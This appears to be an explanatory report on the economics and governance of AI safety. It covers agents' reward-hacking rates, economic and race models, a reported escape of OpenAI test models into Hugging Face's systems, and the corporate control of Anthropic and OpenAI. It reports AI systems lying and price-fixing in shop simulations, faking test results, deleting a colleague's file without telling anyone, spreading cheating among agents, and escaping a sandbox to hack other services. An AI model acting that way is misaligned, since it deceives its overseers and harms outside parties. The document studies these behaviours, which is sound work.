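These tests have no comparison group of models running the same shop without a profit goal, so they can't measure how much the goal contributes. The instructions may also be unusually harsh. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation, quotes a prompt threatening to shut down all but "the most profitable agents". A model might be lying to avoid being shut down, or treating the test as a game in which bluffing is allowed. The cartels described above happened in simulations, although Anthropic has also let Claude run a small real shop in its office.

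The tests show that two models from the same company can respond differently to the same goal. It is less clear whether good behaviour reduces profit. Opus 4.8 was better behaved than its predecessors but earned less, which could be due to its honesty or to other differences. At its highest reasoning setting, it used about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and it also did worse on another benchmark. Andon Labs could separate these explanations by having one model run the shop under two sets of rules, one of which forbids lying and price-fixing.

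### Cheating rates among competing companies

If competition largely determined how models behave, models from competing companies should behave alike. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company launched in December 2026, found large differences. One test measures **reward hacking**, or cheating on a task in a way that satisfies whatever checks the work. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which they cheated.

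*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, a model that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was using and finished without telling anyone.

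The estimates are rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But errors of that size couldn't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Rates also differ widely within companies. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times as often as Opus 5.5. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart in November, and their rates were 18.6% and 8.0%. Google's shareholders and competitors can't have changed much in six days, so the models' design and training must account for most of that difference.

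These figures are strong evidence against the claim that competition forces every company to release a model that cheats, but they don't show that competition has no effect. If competition made every company hurry and so added five points to every model's rate, the gap between the best and worst models would stay the same. Measuring the effect would require comparing developers under different amounts of pressure, and all the companies named here are competing hard. Competition may also improve behavior, since customers have an obvious reason to want an agent that doesn't delete their colleagues' files.

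A low rate in Gray Swan's scenarios doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the three models that resisted So's profit mandate, yet a later Flash model came last in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most susceptible to the mandate, while a later OpenAI model came first in Gray Swan's test. The models and the temptations differed, so these results don't show that either company improved or declined, but they are a reason not to judge a model's honesty by the company that made it. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in every one of its own tests of what models can do.

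Commercial pressure to release quickly could still do lasting damage to a model's behavior if it leaves loopholes in the training tasks, even when nobody mentions profit to the model. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. None of these studies measures how often rushed releases have this effect.

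Cheating can also spread among models that are not competing for anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, and let the agents see what their teammates had submitted. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after seeing an AI reviewer reject the teammate's cheat. The cheating carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

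A company could remove every mention of profit from its agents' instructions and still have this problem. To address it, the company would have to keep accepted cheats out of the agents' shared records and test the agents in teams as well as individually.

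## Do markets punish or reward unsafe AI?

Accelerationists can argue that markets already push companies towards safe AI, because when agents misbehave, their owners lose profit and their developers lose customers. For example, if a company pays for 1,000 hours of computing and its agent spends 100 of them faking test results, the company has wasted a tenth of what it paid. Critics answer that markets reward speed more than safety, and that much of the damage falls on people who are neither owners nor customers.

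### What cheating costs the firm

Pinter's economic model, published in November 2026, describes the loss to an owner whose agent can divert computing capacity to an unauthorised task that earns the agent a proxy score. At a software firm, the agent might look for ways to pass the firm's tests without properly writing the program that customers ordered. After the agent has divided its capacity, the owner hires engineers to work with whatever useful capacity remains.

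The agent also values the firm's profit, perhaps because revenue pays for its computing. It keeps moving capacity to the unauthorised task until the next unit would cost it as much in profit as it would gain in score:

*m* × (marginal profit) = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*)

Here *b* is the capacity the agent diverts to the unauthorised task, and marginal profit is what the firm would earn from one more unit of useful work. *ψ* is the weight the agent puts on its score. The reward for cheating shrinks as the agent cheats more, and shrinks faster when *b*₀ is small. *m* is the share of its profit that the firm can expect to keep, given the chance of an economy-wide disaster.

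With *ψ* = 3 and *b*₀ = 1, the condition gives these results:

| | *m* | Marginal profit | Capacity diverted (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Useful work becomes scarce | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Disaster becomes likely | 0.8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Both | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The second row shows what Pinter calls price discipline. If agents throughout the economy start to cheat more, there is less useful AI work for engineers to complement. Firms then want fewer engineers at the old wage, so the wage falls until every engineer has a job again. Because useful AI work is now scarce and the engineers who complement it are cheap, each unit of it earns more. When marginal profit reaches 1.5, the agent cuts its cheating from 2 units to 1 without anyone having to catch it.

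If honest work pays well enough, the agent won't cheat at all. In the example, the first bit of cheating is worth 3 to the agent, so a marginal profit above 3 from honest work would keep it honest. An agent with a bad goal can therefore behave well, but it may start cheating if profits fall.

This discipline partly works by cutting the pay of engineers who did nothing wrong, and the firm's total profit falls too. The discipline also depends on the agent caring about profit, but in So's experiment, telling models to maximise profit made several of them more dismissive of risks. The two findings are compatible because caring about profit discourages an agent from wasting the firm's computing but gives it no reason to worry about injured workers.

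### How the risk of disaster weakens the discipline

Pinter assumes that cheating also makes an economy-wide disaster more likely, for example because a failure at one firm spreads through shared systems. If there is a 40% chance of losing half of all output, a firm can expect to keep 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 of its profit. The disaster doesn't lower the agent's score, so honest work becomes less attractive by comparison and *b* rises from 2 to 2.75. Pinter calls this aggregate-risk feedback. With both scarcity and the risk of disaster, as in the table's last row, the agent diverts 1.5 units, so the feedback undoes half of the improvement.

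The feedback would disappear if a disaster cut the score by the same proportion as the profit. Pinter's assumption suits an agent that gets its credit as soon as a test passes, but less so one whose developer later lowers the score for work that caused an accident.

The feedback can also leave the economy with two stable outcomes. If agents expect little cheating, they expect firms to keep their profits, so they mostly do honest work. If they expect a lot of cheating, honest work seems pointless, so they cheat too, as in a bank run. In Pinter's illustration, agents divert either about 3% of capacity or about 87%. A third solution, at 35%, is unstable because small errors in the agents' expectations would grow. The chance of disaster is roughly 14% in the good outcome and 99% in the bad one. If agents cared about their scores a fifth more, the good outcome would disappear, so slightly worse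 alignment could cause a sudden, large rise in cheating.

However, this illustration assumes a disaster that destroys 99% of output, and the model doesn't describe how an economy would get from one outcome to the other. The model shows that a market could get stuck with badly behaved AI, but not that this is likely.

### Too much AI, or too little

A firm deciding how much AI to install treats wages and the risk of disaster as fixed. But if every firm installs more, they bid up wages, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more of the new capacity than any single owner expected. The extra diversion also makes a disaster more likely. Pinter finds that firms in a one-industry economy therefore tend to buy too much AI. In his numerical example, they install 1 unit when people would be best off with about 0.86.

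The result can reverse when there are two industries. Suppose a final product combines software with consumer devices, and agents in the software industry do most of the cheating. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The higher price draws software agents back to honest work. In one of Pinter's examples, agents divert 61% of capacity in one industry and 0.25% in the other, and the industry with less cheating has too little AI. A small expansion there helped in 25 of 27 variations of the example, although it reduced total cheating in only 14. The reversal disappears if buyers can easily replace one good with the other. A charge on AI capacity could therefore help in one industry and do harm in another.

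Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that catch fake solutions. This reduces cheating, but by less than each owner expects. When every firm verifies more, production grows and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and restores some of the agents' incentive to cheat. Without the risk of disaster, firms would buy slightly too much verification. With that risk, more verification may or may not help. From the same starting point, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification reliably helps, leaving firms with less AI that they watch more closely.

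Much of this depends on wages, which can change when AI takes over more tasks. In another example, the share of tasks that need people falls from 65% to 55% while the amount of AI stays fixed. Output rises by 5% and wages fall by 11%, but cheating falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6% because useful AI work has become more valuable. People could therefore lose economic influence, as theorists of gradual disempowerment fear, even as AI systems cheat less.

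Pinter's basic model gives each firm its own small agent, whereas real firms rent AI from a few providers. A provider that controlled the agents at many firms would consider that cheating holds down the wages its clients pay, which makes cheating more attractive. It would also consider that a disaster would hurt all its clients at once, which makes cheating less attractive. Either effect can be larger, so concentration in the AI industry could make agents' behaviour better or worse.

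### Estimates from the models themselves

To put realistic numbers into the model, Pinter asked four language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) for three assessments each of 10,000 imaginary software firms over a year. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a shared disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. At these values, the feedback from disaster risk adds almost nothing to the cheating, and the model has no second, bad outcome.

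This is weak reassurance. Pinter acknowledges that the low rate of cheating is largely an input, since the models supplied it directly. The twelve answers are also not independent, because they came from four models with overlapping training data. Claude's and GPT's estimates of diversion without disaster risk were 1% to 2%, while Gemini's and Grok's were 4% to 6.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 are also the models that cheated in more than half of their runs in Gray Swan's tests, so they are questionable sources on how often agents cheat. Two of the 36 detailed scenarios that the models wrote imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Records of how agents in real firms spend their computing time would be much better evidence.

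### Races between developers

The firms in Pinter's model use AI and cannot choose their supplier. AI developers also compete with one another, and economists study that competition with a separate family of models.

The best-known model of an AI race is in "Racing to the precipice", a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to the level of safety it chose.

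If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader will be careful only up to the point where the runner-up would want to overtake. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, and a team gets half the value of winning if its rival wins safely. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, meaning a 60% chance of avoiding disaster. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of the full prize. Staying behind gives it a 60% chance of half the prize, which is worth the same, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If teams got no value from a rival's safe win, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 70%. Races are therefore safest when the leader is far ahead or when teams wouldn't much mind a rival winning safely. The second condition is why there is interest in a windfall clause, a promise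 by AI companies to share any enormous profits.

In later models, the race runs over many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful teams pay more and move more slowly, while careless ones risk a setback that becomes more likely the more often they cut corners. The setback hurts only the careless team, which is an optimistic assumption. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds buyers, who refuse a product if they learn that its developer ignored safety.

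Accelerationists rely on markets to punish unsafe AI, but in a simple model markets can do this only if someone is able to expose it. Suppose two teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and skipping safety doubles a team's speed. A team that skips safety while its rival is careful can win two thirds of the market instead of half, but loses its whole share if buyers find out. If safety only takes time, skipping it is profitable unless buyers have at least a 25% chance of finding out. If safety also costs a tenth of the market's value, that chance has to be at least 40%.

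People seem to behave somewhat like the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those behind chose the unsafe option more often. A game is very different from a company with lawyers and a safety department, but the result suggests watching the companies in third and fourth place as closely as the leader.

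Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much faster a race makes companies go. His model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time, so it usually reduces the danger. Gan asks how large this reduction has to be before a company will accept another month of delay. For a company in a race, the answer is

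*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the market, and *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. With three companies, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, a month of delay has to reduce the danger by about 8.3%. A rule that binds everyone would accept the delay for 0.25%.

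Most of the gap comes from the contest for customers, since a company that waits may lose the market. The rest arises because each company ignores how its speed harms the others' prospects. Together, these two effects produce a race that lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under Gan's common rule. That rule maximises only the companies' joint payoff, so even selfish companies would gain from it if it bound them all.

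In Gan's model, if one company alone slows to the common pace, its rivals cut the share of their computing that goes to capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, whereas a common rule would lower it about four times as much. The model probably understates what one company's example can do, because it leaves out the recruits and customers who reward caution, and Amodei's race to the top relies on them.

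Extra safety work also loses some of its effect. When Gan raises every company's safety research from 5% of its computing to 25%, the racing companies see less risk in going faster and put 75% into capabilities. The danger falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule limits their speed. Pinter's result on verification is similar, because in both models companies or agents respond to better safety by taking more risk, which offsets part of the gain.

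The exact figures are not very reliable. Gan takes the 75% danger and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies put half their computing into capability research, and chooses *κ* to match. He is therefore calculating how large the reward for being first must be if companies race this hard, not showing that they do. When he starts from a 25% danger instead, the common rule still cuts it to about 4%, but a racing company now accepts a month's delay for a reduction of 1.7%.

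More competitors make the problem worse in Gan's main version, where the required reduction rises from 5% with two companies to 10.6% with four. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes aimed at general AI, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could pay to train a frontier model today, so the high cost of computing may be keeping the race smaller.

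Other researchers question whether racing is rational at all. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the view that racing is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that the prize may be smaller than this view assumes, and that racing endangers the racer and makes opponents more likely to race too. Gan also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race for ever if the risk is low but stop if it is high. Danger could therefore restrain companies without any rule, if they recognise it in time. In the same model, slowing down is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities.

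### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment in which the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and looking for its solutions. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they seemed to focus more on how the scoring worked. Either way, they resemble Pinter's agent, which uses its owner's computing power to pursue a score that the owner doesn't value. Pinter cites the attack as an example of how such behaviour can harm other firms.

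The attack was a clear externality, because Hugging Face wasn't buying anything from OpenAI in this test, yet its staff had to detect the intrusion, stop it and work out what had happened. They had already begun when OpenAI's team contacted them. OpenAI later found that its models had used accounts on four other services, and Fortune (2026) reported that another company, Modal Labs, had found OpenAI's agent in its systems.

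Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and $100 million of computing. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that Delangue had decided against suing, though Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) describes a separate suit that OpenAI calls meritless. The $100 million was a demand, so it doesn't measure the damage. The attack didn't ruin Hugging Face, since Nvidia agreed within weeks to buy it for $13 billion, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (2026).

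OpenAI had costs too. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the company spent 3 million hours of chip time on its investigation, probably worth about $7 million, within a range of $4 million to $15 million. Some of this may have come out of its existing research budget. An OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and investors might pay less for shares in a company they didn't trust.

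Whether costs like these are enough depends on how much of the damage they cover. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of such an attack from 60% to 10%. An attack costs the developer $7 million and outsiders $50 million. The safeguard prevents an expected $28.5 million in losses a year, but only $3.5 million of that would fall on the developer, so the developer won't buy it. If an attack also costs the developer $20 million in lost reputation, the safeguard saves the developer an expected $13.5 million a year, so the developer will buy it. The threat of losing reputation can therefore give developers the same incentive as a fine, but only for attacks that become public. Delangue told Forlini he was "not really sure" why any frontier company wouldn't monitor its agents' records constantly, which suggests the incentive had been too weak before July.

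Amodei calls the economic damage from the attack "minimal", but worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No developer could pay for that. A company can't lose more than it owns, so once the possible damage exceeds that amount, markets give it no additional reason to prevent a worse accident.

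### Do buyers pay for safety?

A customer alarmed by the attack could have left OpenAI, but there was no obviously safer supplier to switch to. Anthropic checked its own records after the attack and found three cases of its models doing something similar. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. When every supplier has the same fault, buyers can reward the safer ones only if they know how often each one fails.

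Anthropic evidently thinks that safety attracts business customers, since CIO Dive describes it as building its message to them around safety and security. But that message doesn't show what customers pay for. a16z, Andreessen's venture capital firm, surveyed technology chiefs at large companies about their use of AI. Reasoning models had sped up adoption for 54% of them, who cited quicker results, less time spent writing prompts, easier integration with their own systems, and greater trust because the answers were more accurate. Anthropic's growing share of their spending owed a lot to coding.

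Accuracy is a kind of safety that mainly protects the buyer. Buyers have far less reason to pay extra for a developer that keeps its experimental models securely contained, because an escape would mostly harm strangers. The attack on Hugging Face happened in a test, so it didn't make the service worse for any OpenAI customer. Businesses may well be willing to pay a lot for "safety and security" but almost nothing for the part that protects everyone else.

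Customers sometimes prefer the less safe product. In 2025, OpenAI released a more flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users who had tried it liked it.

Contract renewals would give better evidence than surveys. Researchers could compare companies whose OpenAI contracts happened to expire in the month before the attack with those whose contracts expired in the month after. If the second group left no more often than the first, buyers would seem to care little about an attack on someone other than a customer. If the second group left much more often, accelerationists would have good evidence that markets punish unsafe developers even when customers aren't harmed.

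Switching AI suppliers may also be expensive. Zapier, which sells software for moving between AI suppliers and so has an interest in the subject, found that 74% of business leaders expected disruption if their supplier's services ended. 89% believed they could switch within a month, though those who had tried reported otherwise. Suppose switching costs a company $250,000 and a safer supplier would prevent $100,000 a year in losses from accidents. If the company bears those losses itself, it will switch if it expects to stay with the new supplier for three years, but not if it expects the technology to change again in two. If most of the losses fall on other people, it won't switch in either case.

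High switching costs also strengthen the reward for speed. The a16z survey found that they were rising, which favoured the suppliers that companies had adopted early. Such a market has a high *κ* in Gan's model, because the first developer to arrive keeps its customers. Doubling *κ* in the model raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, while halving it lowers the chance to 49%. Rules that made switching easier could help customers punish unsafe developers and also slow the race. But Gan leaves out what companies earn during the race, and customers who can switch easily can also leave a developer that delays a model for three months of safety tests.

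## Can an AI company bind itself to a public mission?

If customers won't pay a developer to protect strangers, a developer that wants to protect them must sometimes accept lower profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to make this easier by writing a public mission into their legal structures. Their leaders may be sincere about the mission today, but leaders leave or change their minds, so the mission binds the company only if someone else can enforce it and has a reason to.

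### What the directors must do

A **public benefit corporation** is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm. On the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic states that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

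Delaware law, which governs the company, doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each. Directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision, and don't choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic, 2% would be worth about $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply.

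Suppose the chatbot company that charges by the minute becomes a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to help people with everyday problems. Its directors see the chart of answer lengths but keep the nine-minute tax answers, because they say the revenue will pay for a better model next year. A shareholder with $2 million of shares could sue, though customers couldn't, but the padding makes her richer, and a court would probably accept the directors' explanation. If the directors instead shortened the answers and revenue fell, a shareholder who sued over the lost money would have an equally weak case.

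So the law lets directors put the public first but rarely makes them do it. This freedom is still useful, because directors of an ordinary company usually have to justify putting the public first by showing that it serves shareholders' long-term interests. Experts interviewed for the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) also point out that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

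### Who controls Anthropic

Since the law leaves so much to the directors, it matters a great deal who chooses them. In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust", which its trustees manage to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people, as most trusts do. At first the trustees could choose one of Anthropic's five directors. Since February 2026 they have been able to choose four of seven, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

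Anthropic's seven co-founders have a separate source of power. Just before the share sale, the company issued a single share to a firm they own together. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many shares Anthropic sells to others. According to figures in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company.

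| | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | Founders and employees together can overrule it |
| Co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the other three directors | Their special share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | The other 49.9% | They decide a vote only when the founders can't agree among themselves |
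| Employees | A special class of shares that votes on a few protections | Those shares carry no other votes |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | Contracts with the company | Their shares carry almost no votes |

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies the limit on the Trust from a close reading of the full filing. Anthropic had allowed for something similar from the start, explaining in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees can therefore resist outside investors, or the founders alone, but not the founders and staff together. Both groups own shares and would gain from a profitable release that worried the trustees. However, many employees say they joined because of Anthropic's safety practices, so they might side with the trustees.

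The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Four were in place when the company filed: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who only pick directors may not need to be experts on AI models, but they need to notice if the directors stop taking the danger seriously.

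The trustees also have only indirect influence over the decisions that matter. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors, who supervise managers, who decide whether to release a model. The public depends on this chain, and each link has a principal-agent problem like the one at the chatbot company. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on a dangerous release. If they didn't defer, the trustees could replace the directors, but customers would already have the model.

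The Trust can also lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board on 7 October, when one of the Trust's four seats had been vacant since May. Of the six remaining directors, the Trust had chosen three and shareholders had chosen three. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so he would have decided any vote that split the two groups.

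Outsiders have struggled to assess this because Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the Trust. Before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. But loops found a weaker power in the company's charter, which requires Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the directors the Trust chose can try to stop them. A second unpublished agreement might also restrict which directors the Trust can pick.

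KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once the founders leave and their special share lapses, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer could then replace only about a third of the board in any year. It would also take longer to remove directors who had lost interest in the mission.

### What the money allows

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company sold them at $83 and that they ended the day at just over $97. They closed at $88.91 the next day. The public sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs, including money from a private sale to seven companies,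 most of them suppliers, and from extra shares sold through the banks.

The buyers got very little control over Anthropic, which warned that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote. An investor who thinks Anthropic is too cautious can sell her shares but can't vote out its leaders.

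Managers can still face financial pressure in other ways. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures from the amended filing of 2 November. Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. But an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million, mainly because the company spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity at short notice and recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Its commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, had grown to $895.4 billion, spread over roughly two decades.

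About $70.7 billion of this falls due within a year of the end of September. A year of revenue at the latest quarter's level would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than the bill, even before paying employees. But the $117 billion from the share sale would cover the whole bill and leave $46 billion. Anthropic could therefore afford to delay a model for several months, and the share sale made this easier. Falling behind for several years would be much harder to afford, since customers could leave for better models while Anthropic still had to pay for computing.

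Some of Anthropic's lenders and suppliers also own shares in it. Broadcom, for example, provides computing equipment, offers Anthropic financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic shares in November. Such contracts give suppliers rights if Anthropic misses a payment, although Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

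The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. At $88.91 a share, each founder's 240 million shares are worth about $21 billion, so each would keep about $4 billion. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company, a stake then worth about $75 billion, into a fund for public benefit. These gifts make greed a less likely motive, but the founders still have a reason to want a high share price. A founder deciding whether to delay a model could tell herself that the delay would take billions away from charity.

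### A business plan built on faster AI research

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. In the amended filing, Anthropic adds that, by its own estimates, it "may imminently meet" its scaling policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting that definition would trigger additional safety rules.

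So Anthropic expects its future revenue to depend on the same development its safety policy treats as a warning sign. Suppose a director became convinced that the company should stop using AI to speed up its research. She could legally vote to stop, and investors could hardly claim they weren't warned, since the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But she would be voting against the plan those investors had funded, and she would have to persuade three other directors to join her.

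The filing gives little sign that Anthropic would do this alone. Mowshowitz reads it as promising to admit outside evaluators whatever rivals do, but leaving any slowdown to an industry-wide agreement. He also thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing is only indirect evidence of how Anthropic would behave, because its purpose is to tell investors what to expect. Still, a company that expected to give up a lot of money for its mission would have a legal reason to tell investors beforehand.

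### OpenAI's route from charity to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders wanted to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Within a few years it needed more money for computing than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 it set up a commercial arm with capped profits, under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

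The nonprofit's board tested its control on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors pressed the board to reinstate him. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

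According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal. The episode therefore doesn't prove, as people often claim, that investors will defeat any board that puts safety first. It is better evidence of the limits of a board's power to dismiss a chief executive. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't make the staff stay, and without them it would have controlled very little. Anthropic's directors would run the same risk if they removed Amodei, and his co-founders would also still have 50.1% of the general vote.

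In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, and the caps on profit disappeared. To see what difference this makes, suppose that the old caps had entitled investors and staff to the first $1 trillion of payouts and the nonprofit to everything after that:

| Total payouts | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
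|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | $0 | $208 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The real caps were more complicated, but the pattern is the same. The new arrangement is better for the charity if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if AI takes over a large part of the economy, which is when people without jobs or shares would most need the money.

The Foundation did keep strong legal powers. It can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This agreement is more specific than anything Frazier had found in Anthropic's prospectus. A public official is also a party to it, whereas enforcement of Anthropic's balancing duty depends on shareholders being willing to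 sue.

The committee's independence is less certain. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two of the Foundation's directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined it in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as an observer. Ordinarily Altman, or someone he appoints, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to be ready to overrule him. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026, after which halting a release could visibly lower its share price.

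### Reading a cautious act

Holding back a model is strong evidence that a company puts safety first only if a company that cared purely about money would probably have released it. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be safety-minded or purely commercial, and that a safety-minded developer would hold back a certain flawed model 90% of the time. If a purely commercial developer would hold it back 60% of the time, because the flaw would embarrass it, seeing the model held back should raise the observer's confidence that the developer is safety-minded only from 50% to 60%. If a purely commercial developer would hold it back just 10% of the time, that confidence should rise to 90%.

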